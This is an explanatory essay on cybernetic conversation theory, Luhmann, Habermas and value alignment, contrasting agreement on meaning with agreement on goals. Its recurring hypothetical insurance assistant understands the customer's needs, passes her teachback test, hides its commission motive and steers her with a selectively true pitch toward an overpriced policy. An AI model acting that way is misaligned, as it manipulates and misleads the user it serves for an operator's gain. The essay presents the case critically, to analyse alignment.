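# Agreement on meaning and agreement on goals in cybernetic models of humans and machines

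## What are agreement on meaning and agreement on goals?

Cybernetics is the study of systems that adjust their behavior according to the results of their own actions. It took shape in the 1940s around the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and from the beginning it treated animals and machines alike. Two later bodies of work deal with what happens when such systems communicate with each other. Gordon Pask, a British cybernetician who built teaching machines, set out conversation theory in two books in the mid-1970s. It describes how participants come to share concepts by explaining them to each other and checking the explanations. Second-order cybernetics, whose best-known advocate was the Vienna-born physicist Heinz von Foerster, studies feedback systems in which the observer counts as part of the system. The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana added an account of how two systems adapt to each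 other through repeated interaction.

The word "agreement" appears often in this literature, and in ordinary English it can mean agreement on meaning or agreement on goals. A landlord and a tenant can agree on what "rent" means but not on goals, because the landlord wants the rent to go up and the tenant wants it to go down. Defining the two kinds of agreement exactly requires a few terms from cybernetics.

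### Feedback, goals and the observer

Ranulph Glanville, an architect and cybernetician who studied with Pask, explains feedback in *And he was magic* (2001) with the example of a gunner who misses. The gunner sees whether the shot landed short or long, left or right, and adjusts the gun. After enough rounds, the shots land on the target. Feedback is the return of information about the result of one action to guide the next. The gunner needs to know only the size and direction of each miss, not its cause.

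The loop also works with no person in it. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setting and switches the heating on or off. *On Messages* (2017), by Pask's collaborator Bernard Scott, gives this as a classic case of signals that indicate whether a system has reached or kept its goal. A goal here is just a reference state that a system acts to reach and then hold, and the system need not want anything. If *r* is the setting and *x* the measured temperature, the error is *e* = *r* − *x*, and the thermostat acts to bring *e* towards zero. Wiener, quoted in von Foerster's *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991), says only that the behaviour of such systems "may be interpreted as directed toward the attainment of a goal".

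Goals in this thin sense can conflict even without words or minds. For example, a room might have two controllers, one running a heater set to 22 degrees and the other running a cooler set to 18. At 20 degrees, the heater's error is 22 − 20 = +2, so it heats, and the cooler's error is 18 − 20 = −2, so it cools. Both thermometers show 20, so the controllers have the same information about the room and differ only in the temperature each works towards. Between 18 and 22 degrees, any change that shrinks one error enlarges the other. Outside that range, a change towards it shrinks both errors.

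Between the two settings, the controllers have a **conflict of interest**, meaning that an outcome better for one is worse for the other, whether or not they understand each other. Participants with **agreement on goals** prefer the same outcomes and act to bring them about. Two systems can conflict over some outcomes and not others, as the controllers in the room do.

An engineer who describes this room from outside and reads off both settings takes the stance of first-order cybernetics. Von Foerster objected that observers have no such outside position. He argued that it takes a brain to write a theory of the brain, so a complete theory of the brain has to account for its own writing. By the same reasoning, a cybernetician who studies circular systems has to account for his or her own activity, and cybernetics becomes the "cybernetics of cybernetics".

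If a goal is something an observer reads into behaviour, it matters who is observing and from what position. A customer who chats with a sales assistant may see someone trying to help. The manager, who pays the assistant's commission and knows the monthly target, may describe the same behaviour differently.

### Pask's circle

Conversation theory starts from the **participant**, which is any coherent, self-maintaining point of view that can converse. Pask did not tie participants to bodies, so a group of people can make up a single participant, and one person can contain two. *Conversation and Design* (Glanville, 2008) gives the example of a designer who makes a mark on paper, then looks at it as a viewer would and finds something they had not intended when drawing it.

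Pask used **concept** to mean a bundle of procedures that produces or recognises something, whereas in everyday use the word means something like a definition. Paul Pangaro (2017), in *Questions for conversation theory or conversation theory in one hour*, illustrates the difference with a pencil. A person could repeat the description "A pencil can be used for writing on paper" without being able to write a word. If told to hold the graphite end against the paper and press hard enough to leave a mark, the person can write, and a concept in Pask's sense has to include that practical part.

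His own example is the circle. Participant A makes a circle with a compass on a flat surface. Participant B makes one by slicing a cylinder straight across. In the notation that Pangaro reproduces, T stands for the topic, a circle. A composes T from two other topics, P and Q (the compass and the plane), while B composes it from R and S, here the cylinder and the cut. A conversation between them could run like this:

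1. They settle on circles as the topic. This takes a small conversation of its own, though often a tacit one.
2. A asks B *how* to make a circle. B answers with a procedure: take a cylinder, cut it at right angles to its axis, look at the edge of the cut.
3. A asks *why* that works. Every point on the curved surface of the cylinder lies at the same distance from the axis, so every point on the edge of the cut lies at the same distance from the middle. A compass gets the same result by keeping its two legs at a fixed opening, and A can now connect the new procedure with the old one.
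4. A tries it. Pask wanted learners to show their understanding in something they made as well as in words, and for his teaching systems he built a "modelling facility", which Glanville describes as a special-purpose plugboard computer on which the learner wired up a model of the topic.
5. A explains the cylinder method back to B, in different words, and B compares this with what B had in mind. Then they change places, and B learns the compass.

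The fifth step is **teachback**, a test of understanding in which the listener explains the topic back in a different way and the first speaker compares this explanation with the original. The wording must differ because a learner who repeats the original unchanged has shown only that he is what Glanville calls "a tolerable parrot". In Scott's account of the theory, **understanding** a topic means being able to teach it back on both levels, with a demonstration and with an explanation of how and why. Understanding remains open to further tests. For example, a learner who can explain the cylinder method but can't apply it to a salami has a limited understanding of it.

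By the end, each participant can run the other's procedure. Pangaro writes the result as T*, which either participant can reproduce from P* and Q* or from R* and S*. The asterisks mark what the participants share. A's own T and B's own T still differ, because each participant has experiences of circles that the other lacks.

Conversation theory also differs here from the engineer's theory of communication, in which a message travels down a channel and arrives more or less intact. In Glanville's account, meaning does not travel. I cannot look inside your understanding, so I can only build my own version of it, present that to you, and let you judge how close it is. Agreement is a close similarity, short of identity, that the participants find in this way. **Agreement on meaning** therefore means that each participant can reproduce and use the other's concept, as far as their exchanges, which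 are the only evidence they have, can show.

Scott concedes that ordinary conversations only approximate Pask's scheme, since speakers do not regularly check their understanding by teachback. They assume they have understood each other, which usually works. When it fails, everyone thinks that everyone else knows what is going on.

The circle example leaves open what the circles are for. Suppose A and B both make round lids and are bidding for the same order. After their conversation, each has a second way of making lids, and they agree about circles as fully as the theory requires, but each still wants the order.

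Participants can also talk about their goals, but agreement about a goal is still agreement on meaning. In Pangaro's outline, a conversation begins with a participant's goal and may reach agreement on "concepts, intent, values". He describes this agreement as a sufficiently shared understanding of intent and values, which doesn't require shared goals. A can pass a teachback test on B's intentions ("you need this order to keep the factory open") while hoping to win the order from B.

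### Structural coupling

Two systems can also come to fit each other without explaining anything, by repeatedly interacting and changing each other. Maturana called this **structural coupling**. For example, when someone wears a new shoe, the leather stretches and the skin hardens, and after some weeks the shoe is comfortable on that foot and on few others.

How an event changes a system depends on the system. Maturana therefore called such an event a "trigger". Pangaro uses the word for conversation because "input" misrepresents how a participant relates to what comes from outside. The same remark can change two listeners in different ways and leave a third, who has heard it before, unchanged.

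Musicolour, a machine Pask built in the mid-1950s, illustrates coupling between a person and a machine. It produced a light show from a musician's playing. According to Pangaro, the machine first responded to notes in whatever pitch range the musician was using. If the musician stayed in that range for more than 10 or 15 seconds, the response weakened and drifted to higher or lower notes. The musician noticed, changed the playing to bring the lights back, and the cycle started again. Pask's followers say that the machine got "bored", a figure of speech for a change in its settings. Musician and machine each altered what the other did next, and neither had to teach anything back. A smooth performance does not show whether the partners in a settled coupling are also working towards the same state.

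### An assistant that sells insurance

A commercial case brings these terms together. An assistant program on a website helps a person choose insurance for the contents of her flat. The operator of the website earns a commission of 20 per cent, so it earns more when she buys more. With invented figures, the choice might look like this:

| Policy | Cover | Price per year | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
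| Basic | Fire and theft | €150 | €30 |
| Standard | The same, plus water damage | €240 | €48 |
| Premium | The same, plus small accidents such as a cracked phone screen | €420 | €84 |

The person has €2,000 in savings and wants protection against any loss her savings couldn't cover. A fire, a burglary or a burst pipe could cost more than that, but a cracked screen would not, so the standard policy suits her best. Moving from basic to standard benefits both sides, since she gets cover she needs and the operator earns another €18. Moving from standard to premium earns the operator another €36 but costs her €180 a year for repairs she could afford anyway. As with the heater and the cooler, their interests conflict over only one part of the range.

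The program has a goal in the cybernetic sense if it adjusts its advice to some measured result. The operator chooses that result, which could be how well the policy fits or a commission target. The customer cannot tell which from a friendly tone. Pask's definition allows the program and the operator to be counted as two participants, but it is simpler to treat them as one as long as the program works towards the operator's target.

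Suppose the person types that she wants to be "fully covered". To decide what that includes, she goes through the flat, estimates what each mishap would cost, and strikes out everything under €2,000. The program compares a list of risks with the terms of each policy. Like the compass and the cylinder, the two procedures can lead to the same result. Teachback would show whether they do. The program might reply that she can handle small repairs herself and needs a policy for losses that would wipe out her savings. If she accepts this and can explain in turn what the standard policy would and would not pay for, the two agree on meaning. But the program might have taken "fully covered" as a request for the top-tier policy.

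Two possible readings of the phrase and two ways of paying the operator make four cases.

| | **Goals agree** (the operator earns its fee only if the policy fits her needs) | **Goals do not agree** (the operator earns a commission on the price) |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning agrees** ("fully covered" = any loss beyond her savings) | The program recommends the standard policy, and she buys it. | The program restates her need correctly, then uses what it has learned of her worries to steer her to the premium policy. |
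| **Meaning does not agree** (the program takes "fully covered" as "top tier") | The program recommends the premium policy by mistake. She asks why she would need cover for a phone screen, and the program corrects the advice, because a bad fit earns nothing. | The program recommends the premium policy by the same mistake. The sale brings in more commission, so its feedback gives it no reason to correct the advice. |

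The program recommends the premium policy in three of the four cells, once to steer her towards it and twice because it has misread "fully covered", so she cannot tell from the recommendation alone which case she is in. With teachback, she asks the program to explain her needs back to her and can find out whether it has misread her, which is the fault Pask designed the test to catch. The test does not separate the two cases in the top row, because the program correctly describes what she wants in both, even though in one it uses that information to steer her towards the premium policy.

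Pask's theory explains in detail how two participants get from the bottom row of this table to the top. It is much less clear what the theory can explain about a conversation in the top right cell, where the participants understand each other but want different things.

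## Do these theories assume cooperative partners?

The simplest explanation for this gap would be that conversation theory takes the good will of both partners for granted. The best evidence for this comes from Glanville. In *And he was magic*, he listed what a conversation requires of the people in it, which as far as he knew nobody had done before. He said the list was also a portrait of Pask, and much of it reads like a description of a generous friend.

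### Glanville's requirements

Eight of the requirements are "operational", meaning that the mechanism of conversation does not work without them. At least two participants must be willing to take part, and they need a topic. Each must form their own understanding of it, present that understanding, and remember enough of what they meant to compare it with the reply. They must be able to pause the conversation to discuss a misunderstanding, and they need some way to begin and end.

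The other ten are "inspirational" and concern attitude. Participants should recognise that the other person understands things differently, respect that difference, listen, keep an open mind and be willing to learn. They should welcome surprises, accept that the outcome of the conversation belongs to everyone in it, and be willing not to force their own view on the other person. Glanville adds that forcing a view is easy "especially in power relationships", is all too common and destroys the conversation. He finds that generosity and openness underlie the whole list and that both depend on trust. He also asks participants to be honest about their views and their motives for talking.

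The insurance program that works for commission does well on the operational list. It takes part, keeps to the topic, builds a model of what the customer wants, restates it in new words and corrects itself when she objects. It fails on honesty because it hides its motive. It is less clear whether it also forces its view on her, since she can still refuse the premium policy.

By Glanville's standard, the two are not having a conversation in the strict sense. He can define the word that way, but the definition doesn't help the customer, who would have to know the program's motive to tell whether she was in a conversation. Glanville treats each participant as a **black box** to the other, a system that one knows only from how it behaves when one interacts with it. He also notes that our picture of another person may work because it is correct or because "the other chooses to act in the manner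 they believe we expect", as a skilled salesman does.

Glanville writes that these attitudes give a conversation a chance of happening and succeeding, so a defender could call the list an ideal. But then the list is advice, and it doesn't explain what happens when one partner ignores it. Elsewhere Glanville builds good will into his definition of interaction. In *A Cybernetic Musing*, he objects that Brown, a critic who feared the social consequences of cybernetics, had failed to see that "interaction involves partnership".

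### What Pask meant by conflict

Pask's own account allows for more conflict. In *The Limits of Togetherness* (1980), he calls conversation a mechanism of conflict resolution and considers it pointless where there are no differences, since participants who already shared every concept would have nothing to exchange. He also allows for conversations in which participants agree to be at loggerheads.

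Suppose the landlord and the tenant talk for an hour about next year's rent. By the end each can state the other's case accurately, and they agree that they want different amounts. For Pask this counts as an agreement, and it is useful because they now know that their quarrel does not come from a misunderstanding, for example about whether the rent includes heating. But the tenant still has to pay something on the first of the month, and this agreement doesn't settle the amount.

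So Pask did not expect harmony. The problem is what he meant by conflict. The kind he worked out formally is incompatibility between procedures. For example, one person draws a circle with a compass, and another draws a polygon with more and more sides until its outline is close enough to a circle. Each construction works well alone, but if both have to run on the same plane at the same time, they interfere with each other.

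A clash of this kind is different from a conflict of interest, and either can occur without the other. Two friends decorating a poster may share the goal of a good-looking circle in the middle, while their procedures for drawing it interfere with each other. The two lid makers bidding for the same order could both use a compass, each in their own workshop, so that their procedures don't clash, but each would still be better off if the other lost the bid.

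The remedies differ as well. The friends can take turns, use a second sheet of paper, or notice that the polygon approaches the compass circle and drop one of the methods. Neither has to give up anything they care about. The lid makers have no such remedy, because there is only one order.

### Obeying, disagreeing and breaking down

Pask also allows participants to reach agreement by commanding and obeying, which fits poorly with the ordinary meaning of "agreement". Suppose A orders B to learn the compass method, and B practises until B can draw the circle and explain why it comes out round. A and B now share the concept, just as they would if B had asked to learn it out of curiosity. Pask's notation records what each participant can reproduce but has no way to record why B went along.

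Teachback filters out people who follow orders they can't explain, but not the many who understand what they are submitting to. Glanville gives an example of the first kind, in which a film sergeant major roars that recruits don't need to understand why they march. He classes the scene as communication by code, not conversation. But a tenant who signs at a higher rent because he has nowhere else to go can explain the lease as well as a tenant who thinks the rent is fair, so both would pass teachback. Power can also work without commands, as when one partner can predict the other far better. The Norwegian sociologist Stein Bråten called this model power.

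In the same 1980 paper, Pask holds that one cannot "disagree" with a machine and can only call it broken. This seems right for a pocket calculator. If it shows 5 for 2 + 2, nobody argues with it, because the answer departs from its specification. But Pask makes an exception for populations of interacting machines, so he cannot be ruling out disagreement because of what a thing is made of.

The insurance program shows the limits of the remark. If the program takes "fully covered" to mean "top tier", it has arguably broken down, at least from the customer's side. If it interprets her correctly and steers her to the premium policy anyway, it is working as its operator intended, so "broken" is the wrong word. She still has a real disagreement, and it makes sense to direct it at the operator.

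### Students who argued with the machine

The remark is even odder because some of Pask's students had found a way to argue with his machines. Pask had been building adaptive teaching devices since 1954. One of them, SAKI, trained people to operate card punches. It measured their mistakes and hesitations on single keys and sequences, and used these measurements to generate the next exercises.

Pask (1966), in *A Brief Account of Work on Adaptive Teaching and Measuring Systems*, describes how the simplest machine of this kind works. It shows the student a problem as a pattern of lamps, and the student answers by pressing buttons. The machine can make a problem easier or solve part of it, and Pask calls this "co-operative assistance". Write *μ* for the amount of help and *c* for the student's rate of correct answers. After each round the machine updates *c* and sets the next *μ* by a rule:

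- make *μ* as small as possible, provided that *c* is not falling;
- if *μ* does not go down, *c* must be going up.

One could naturally call this a game, partly competitive and partly cooperative, though Pask doesn't use the word in this paper. The machine keeps taking help away, which a tired student may not want, but the condition on *c* stops it from simply making the student fail. Pask calls teaching a form of control, and takes the conversation between a tutor and a student as the typical case.

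His data suggest that students did gain from the machine's way of controlling them. In one experiment, they had to learn two rules for responding to groups of lamps. They needed an average of 274 trials to reach the required standard with the full adaptive machine, 343 when a chance mechanism picked which rule to practise, and 371 when the difficulty rose by fixed steps regardless of how they were doing. If a student's aim is to learn the skill quickly, the student's and the machine's goals agree over the session as a whole, even if they might differ on a particular problem.

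For a few students, the difficulty of the problems swung up and down instead of rising steadily. Pask found runs of mistakes that appeared deliberate, followed by changes in what the machine did. He concluded that these students were trying to "talk to" the machine in the only way it allowed. They told him that they had "become involved" with it. With more elaborate machines, and for some skills, about 30 per cent of students behaved this way. Pask could suppress this behaviour by adding a delay or a chance event to the feedback loop, so that students no longer saw the effects of their mistakes.

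Pask's reading is plausible, but his evidence fits more than one motive. A student may fail on purpose to get a more interesting exercise or to get an easier one. In the second case, the student exploits the machine's rule, which treats faked and real mistakes alike, to get more help than the machine is set to give. The machine then has false information about the student's skill. In these experiments Pask came close to identifying a conflict of interest between student and machine, but he treated it as a shortage of vocabulary.

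Suppressing the fake mistakes often made the more elaborate machines unstable in other ways, so Pask built what he called a metasystem, which let students state openly which type of exercise they preferred. If student and machine chose differently, the machine weighted the two choices by a number between 0 and 1 that rose with the student's success. In some versions this number was the probability that the student's choice would win. Students started at 0, with no say, and reached 1, with full control, once they had mastered the skill. Pask reports, without giving figures, that metasystems taught better than the simpler machines.

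Under this arrangement, students no longer have to fake mistakes to influence the exercise, and doing so now reduces their influence. It works without the student and machine agreeing about the exercise. Pask settled their differences by dividing control between them, and the designer decided how. The designer also decided which answers were correct, and therefore what counted as success. That may be reasonable for a class in punching cards, where everyone knows what the student came for. It would be less reasonable if the designer earned money for every extra hour of practice.

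### A dilemma that talk does not remove

Long before 1980, game theorists had a standard way to write down what each side stands to gain. The best-known example is the **prisoner's dilemma**, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. Suppose the two lid makers share a metal press. Each can pay €300 a year to have it serviced, and every service saves each of them €200 in breakdowns. If both pay, each spends €300, saves €400 and ends up €100 ahead.

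| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | A gains €100, B gains €100 | A loses €100, B gains €200 |
| **A does not pay** | A gains €200, B loses €100 | Both get €0 |

If B pays, A gets €200 by not paying and €100 by paying. If B doesn't pay, A gets nothing by not paying and loses €100 by paying. Either way A is better off not paying, and the same holds for B. So neither pays, and both miss the €100 each would have gained if both had paid.

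Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma*, proposes a solution based on **metagames**, in which players choose policies that depend on each other's policies. Suppose B's policy is "I pay if A pays", and A's is "I pay if and only if that is B's policy". Both then pay. If B alone changes policy, A stops paying and B ends up with nothing or a loss. If A alone stops paying, B stops too, and A gets nothing. Neither gains by changing alone, so cooperation is an equilibrium. Howard presents this solution as descriptive, not normative, so it explains how cooperation can be stable without prescribing it.

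Robinson (1975), in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma*, had already argued that metagames leave the paradox in place. Suppose B convinces A to cooperate, through metagames or any other means. B can now do better by defecting, because A pays and B collects €200 instead of €100. A can reason the same way about B, so the players are back in a game with the same structure as the original.

Howard's equilibrium holds as long as the policies are binding or each player can see and react to the other's policy. Robinson's objection applies when players can announce a policy and then act differently, as they can in an ordinary conversation. The phrase "any other means" would include a conversation that met all of Pask's conditions. A and B could teach each other the table above, including why both should pay, but B would still gain €100 by not paying after A had paid.

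Pask knew of this line of work. In *The Limits of Togetherness* he cites Robinson on the prisoner's dilemma, which models conflicting interests, and on the "cybernetics of power". However, the conflict he formalises in that paper is between procedures.

### Von Foerster's imperative

Von Foerster's ethical rule in second-order cybernetics, to act always so as to increase the number of choices, might seem to fill the gap. A partner who followed it would not trick the customer into a policy or leave the tenant with nowhere else to go.

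Von Foerster says explicitly, however, that such a rule addresses only the person who adopts it. He traced moral codes to people who see themselves as standing outside the world, watching it, and so feel able to tell others "Thou shalt". People who see themselves as part of what they observe can only say "I shall", and for him this is where ethics begins. He quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that anyone who hears a law of the form "Thou shalt" first thinks, "And what if I do not do it?" Wittgenstein's answer was that reward and punishment in ethics must lie in the action itself. A partner who doesn't care about that kind of reward has no reason to comply. Von Foerster offers no way to make him, and on his own terms he couldn't, since a rule he imposed on someone else would be a moral code.

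Even a partner willing to follow von Foerster's rule of increasing the number of choices would need to know whose choices to count. If the insurance program added nine more policies to its list, the customer would have twelve to choose from but would be less likely to find the standard one. A three-year contract would give the operator more options next year and the customer fewer. The rule doesn't settle such cases, where interests conflict.

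He is more useful on obedience. He complains that people build hierarchies in which nobody can locate responsibility, because everyone can say, "I was told to do 'X.'" He holds that the person who obeys has made a choice and must answer for it, an aspect of commands that Pask's notation leaves out. But he offers this as an ethical point and has no model of what a person does under pressure.

Von Foerster also tells a story about a friend who grew up in Marrakesh, on the street between the Jewish and the Arab quarters, and as a boy listened to both sides. Von Foerster asked him who was right, and the friend said both were. When von Foerster objected that only one of them could have the truth, the friend replied that the problem was trust, not truth. "I understood," von Foerster says. "The problem is understanding." But this replaces his friend's problem with a different one, since neighbours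 can understand each other's beliefs very well and still have good reason not to trust each other.

### What is assumed, modelled and absent

Glanville does assume cooperation, since he makes honesty and generosity conditions of conversation. Pask assumes less: his participants have to be willing to engage, but they may differ, give orders, obey, or end in dispute. He models in detail how their understandings differ, how their procedures interfere with each other and, in the teaching machines, how a student and a machine can divide control of a lesson. He does not model what each participant stands to gain or lose from the outcome, even when they make their goals a topic of conversation, as designers who use his theory do with their clients.

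If the operator of the insurance program gave up its commission, it would no longer have any reason to push the premium policy, but a description of the conversation in Pask's notation would not have to change.

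## Does understanding a partner's goal lead to sharing it?

Pask's notation would not need to record goals if understanding a goal always led to sharing it. Someone who could reproduce all the customer's reasons for wanting protection against ruinous losses might then start to want it for her too. People do sometimes come to share a goal this way. For example, a manager who spends a day at the complaints desk may leave wanting shorter queues. But something besides understanding has to happen, and a machine as simple as a cooler can be used to illustrate what.

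### Storing a goal and acting on it

Suppose an engineer adds a memory to the cooler in the room with two controllers and stores the heater's setting of 22 degrees in it. The cooler can now compute the heater's error as well as its own, and so predict when the heater will turn on. But only the cooler's own error, measured from 18 degrees, controls the cooling. The engineer could even use the stored setting to start the cooling a minute earlier, so that the cooler works against the heater more effectively. For the two machines to share a goal, 22 would have to replace 18 in the comparison that controls the cooling, and making the memory more accurate doesn't change that comparison.

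For Pask, a concept is a bundle of procedures, so anyone who has the concept of a goal must be able to run the procedures that reach it. But people often do this with goals they oppose. A chess player looking for her opponent's best move works out how she would win from the other side of the board, then makes a move that prevents it. Teachback can show that a participant can run a procedure when asked to in conversation, but it doesn't show what the participant will do afterwards, or for whose benefit.

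### A teachback that the seller passes

The insurance program that works for commission can pass the whole test. After the customer explains what she means by "fully covered", the program replies that she needs insurance against the kind of loss that would force her to borrow, and that she can use her savings to repair everything else. The program has used new wording and stated both the reason and the procedure correctly.

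She then tries the program on two cases she hasn't mentioned. A laptop worth €700 falls off the table, and a burst pipe ruins €5,000 worth of furniture. The program assigns the first loss to her savings and the second to the insurance. It has now given both the explanation and the demonstration that Scott's account of understanding requires.

Its next message recommends the premium policy, which also insures her screens, on the grounds that her savings keep her from having to borrow and every cracked screen reduces them. Nothing in the message is false, and it starts from her own reason, but it leaves out the arithmetic. If a repair costs €250, the extra €180 a year pays off only if she needs more than two such repairs in three years. The operator earns the higher commission on the premium policy.

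A suspicious customer could reverse the test and ask about the program's own goal. Suppose the program answers that it only wants to find her the best fit, she explains this back in her own words, and it confirms that she has understood. In teachback, the first speaker judges whether the explanation matches. This works well when the topic is the customer's needs, because she is the judge. But the program is the judge of whether she has understood its aims, so she can pass the test even if what it told her is false.

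### Understood and refused

Niklas Luhmann, a German sociologist who drew on von Foerster and Maturana for his theory of society, defined communication in a way that separates understanding from acceptance. *Unlocking Luhmann*, a dictionary of his concepts, explains that every communication combines three selections. When a friend says that it is raining, the **information** is the weather, which he selected from everything he could have mentioned. The **utterance** is his act of saying it, perhaps because he would rather stay at home. **Understanding** means telling these two apart. A rumbling stomach communicates nothing in this sense, because nobody thinks the person chose to make the sound.

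For Luhmann, understanding completes the communication, but it requires much less than it does for Pask. The listener needs only to attribute some information and some reason for speaking to the speaker, even if the listener is mistaken or the speaker is deceiving him. Luhmann also places thoughts outside social systems. The next message just has to be able to refer to what someone said or why they said it.

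The next message can also be a refusal. Luhmann treats acceptance as separate from understanding and less probable. He holds that language makes understanding probable, but that acceptance depends on other devices, which he calls symbolically generalised media. Money is one of them. If a stranger asks a tenant to paint her kitchen, he will probably decline even though he understands the request, but he may agree if she offers him €300.

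Luhmann calls a communicated refusal a **contradiction**. Suppose the tenant pays €800 a month, the landlord asks for €900 from January, and the tenant writes back that he won't pay it. Neither can now rely on his expectations of the other. They may still compromise, or the tenant may move out. But the refusal can also become the subject of their next messages, in a pattern that *Unlocking Luhmann* describes as "I won't do what you want, if you don't do what I want." The landlord replies that in that case he won't replace the boiler. The tenant holds back part of the December rent, and the landlord sends a formal warning.

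By this point each of them again knows to expect opposition from the other, and each refusal gives the other side a reason to refuse in turn. Luhmann regards such a conflict as a social system of its own. He calls it a parasite because it absorbs the resources of the system in which it grew, much as writing letters about the boiler takes up time that someone could have spent fixing it. *World Politics and Conflict Systems* applies the idea to international politics. It describes conflicts as self-reproducing systems that sometimes absorb the political system and are sometimes absorbed by it.

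The tenant and landlord can keep quarrelling without misunderstanding each other. The quarrel depends on their reading each other's letters correctly, since a refusal wouldn't provoke the landlord if he mistook it for consent. Better understanding may even make refusal more likely, for example if the tenant works out that the rent increase has nothing to do with the landlord's costs.

Gonnet (2018), in *Conflict and social order in Niklas Luhmann systems theory*, argues that Luhmann's theory includes conflict formally but explains it weakly, because it only partly recognises the social conditions that make conflict viable. The rent dispute supports this criticism. Luhmann can describe how one refusal leads to another, but the messages alone don't show how long the tenant can keep refusing. That depends on what €100 a month means to him and what other flats cost. Luhmann, like Pask, allows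 that people can understand each other and still disagree, but neither accounts for what they stand to gain or lose.

### Making goals a subject of conversation

People whose goals differ can talk about those goals. Dubberly and Pangaro's article for interaction designers, *What is conversation?*, distinguishes coordinating, where the goals are fairly clear, from collaborating, where people negotiate the goals themselves. In one example, two people want to eat together. One prefers Italian food, and the other doesn't want to spend much or listen to opera during dinner.

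In their model, collaboration is a loop. The participants agree on a goal, then on an action, and carry it out. If the action doesn't achieve the goal, they adjust it and try again. When they run out of reasonable options, they go back and revise the goal.

Talk of this kind can produce a shared goal where there was none. Neither diner set out to find a cheap trattoria without music, and each can only arrive at that idea by learning what the other dislikes. But it helps that both would rather eat together than alone, and it helps if they are honest. A diner who wants the burger place round the corner may well get his way by falsely claiming that opera gives him headaches. Dubberly and Pangaro call conversation "a requisite for agreeing on goals", which allows for conversations that end without agreement.

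They describe a safeguard for coordination that requires less sincerity. B agrees to do something for A in return for payment. A checks whether the result is what she wanted and pays only if it is. This can work between people who don't care about each other's aims, if the buyer can judge the result. The insurance customer would find that hard, because the premium policy pays out for a burst pipe just as the standard policy does. She could make a claim, receive the money and never notice that she had bought too much cover.

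### Habermas and the sincere speaker

Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher and Luhmann's best-known opponent, tied understanding much more closely to agreement. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he distinguished two ways of dealing with other people through language. In **communicative action**, people coordinate their plans by convincing each other. A speaker claims that what he says is true, appropriate and sincere, and the listener can challenge any of these claims and ask for reasons. In **strategic action**, each person pursues his own success and tries to influence what the other does. He may do this openly, as in haggling, or manipulate the other person while pretending to convince them, as the program with the commission does.

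Habermas held that speech by its nature aims at reaching understanding, and that strategic uses depend on this. For example, a lie works only on someone who takes it as sincere. His word for understanding, *Verständigung*, can mean both understanding someone and coming to an agreement with them, and he meant the more demanding sense, in which the listener accepts the speaker's claims. In later work he allowed for a weaker kind, in which someone sees that another person has good reasons for a plan, given that person's preferences, but doesn't adopt those reasons. A tenant, for instance, may see why the landlord wants €900 in rent and still not want to pay it.

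Habermas makes a strong case for what people can achieve by talking when they are honestly trying to convince each other. But he includes sincerity in his definition of communicative action, so he can't conclude that two people are sincere because they understand each other.

### Language as a condition for shared values

LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that people and AI systems cannot robustly align their values without linguistic communication. His first evidence is that parents pass on many norms and goals to their children, much of it through language, even though the children are as intelligent as they are, are only partly under their control, and may have different values. This is a fair point, but children also depend on their parents and usually love them, so language may not be the only reason they adopt their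 parents' goals. A teenager, for example, can recite a curfew without intending to keep it.

LaCroix's main argument uses the **principal-agent problem** from economics, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) whose interests may differ. The economists Laffont and Martimort showed that if the agent has no private information, the principal can offer a contract that makes the agent do exactly what the principal would have done. LaCroix concludes that the root of the problem is missing information, and that language transfers complex information more flexibly than anything else.

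In the insurance case, suppose the customer lets the program buy the policy for her. If she knows the commission rates, she can promise the operator a bonus of €40 for buying the standard policy. The operator then earns €48 + €40 = €88, more than the €84 from the premium policy. She pays €280 in all instead of €420. The operator now prefers the same policy as she does, so their goals agree on this choice. This agreement came from the bonus, since the program understood her needs equally well before she offered it.

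The contract also shows that, besides describing her needs, she must know what the operator earns and be able to check what it bought. A shared language lets the operator tell her clearly about the commission but gives it no reason to do so. LaCroix includes a case that more talk between the two sides wouldn't solve, in which both know the facts, the agent misstates them, and no third party can establish who is right.

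None of this refutes LaCroix, who says that language is not sufficient for aligning values. He argues persuasively that language is highly valuable, above all between partners who already want the same thing. For example, if one player picks a number and both win a prize when the other guesses it, their interests are identical, but the guesser will usually be wrong until someone tells him the number.

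### What shared concepts contribute

A partner who wants to help can also mistake what a person wants by misjudging how that person sees the situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee. She prefers a small bakery to a fast-food place, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she walks to the fast-food place. An observer who assumes she knows the way concludes that she prefers the fast-food place.

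This is a known weakness of **inverse reinforcement learning**, in which a program watches someone's behaviour and infers the rewards they are pursuing. The usual method looks for the reward *R* that best explains the path, on the assumption that the person plans with a correct map. Rane and colleagues infer *R* together with the simplified map *m* that the person has in mind:

P(*R*, *m* | path) ∝ P(path | *R*, *m*) · P(*R*, *m*)

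They also give an upper limit for how far the results on the real task can differ between an observer who allows for *m* and one who doesn't:

gap ≤ *γ* · *R*max / (1 − *γ*)² · *d*

Here *d* is the largest difference between the two maps' predictions of an action's outcome, *R*max is the largest possible reward, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on later rewards. If *γ* rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the factor *γ*/(1 − *γ*)² rises from 90 to 9,900. So in the worst case, a small difference in concepts can do a lot of damage when the task requires planning far ahead.

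To test whether such errors occur in practice, they built three small mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. The obstacles were blocks of nine squares, and some blocks had a paler square, or "notch", that a walker could pass through. Some simulated walkers used the notches, while others treated every block as solid. In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink but ignored the notches, so it could reach pink in only one maze and went to yellow in the other two. The model that inferred only rewards concluded with great confidence that the walker preferred yellow. The model that inferred rewards and maps together correctly concluded that it preferred pink.

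Rane and colleagues also showed the paths to 100 people, of whom 70 per cent judged the hardest case correctly and 98 or 99 per cent judged each of the other three correctly. The people's judgments correlated at 0.97 with the joint model and at 0.76 with the rewards-only model, but four scenarios are weak evidence of how people reason. The researchers also knew in advance which feature of the maze a walker might overlook, and a program watching a real person would not have that information.

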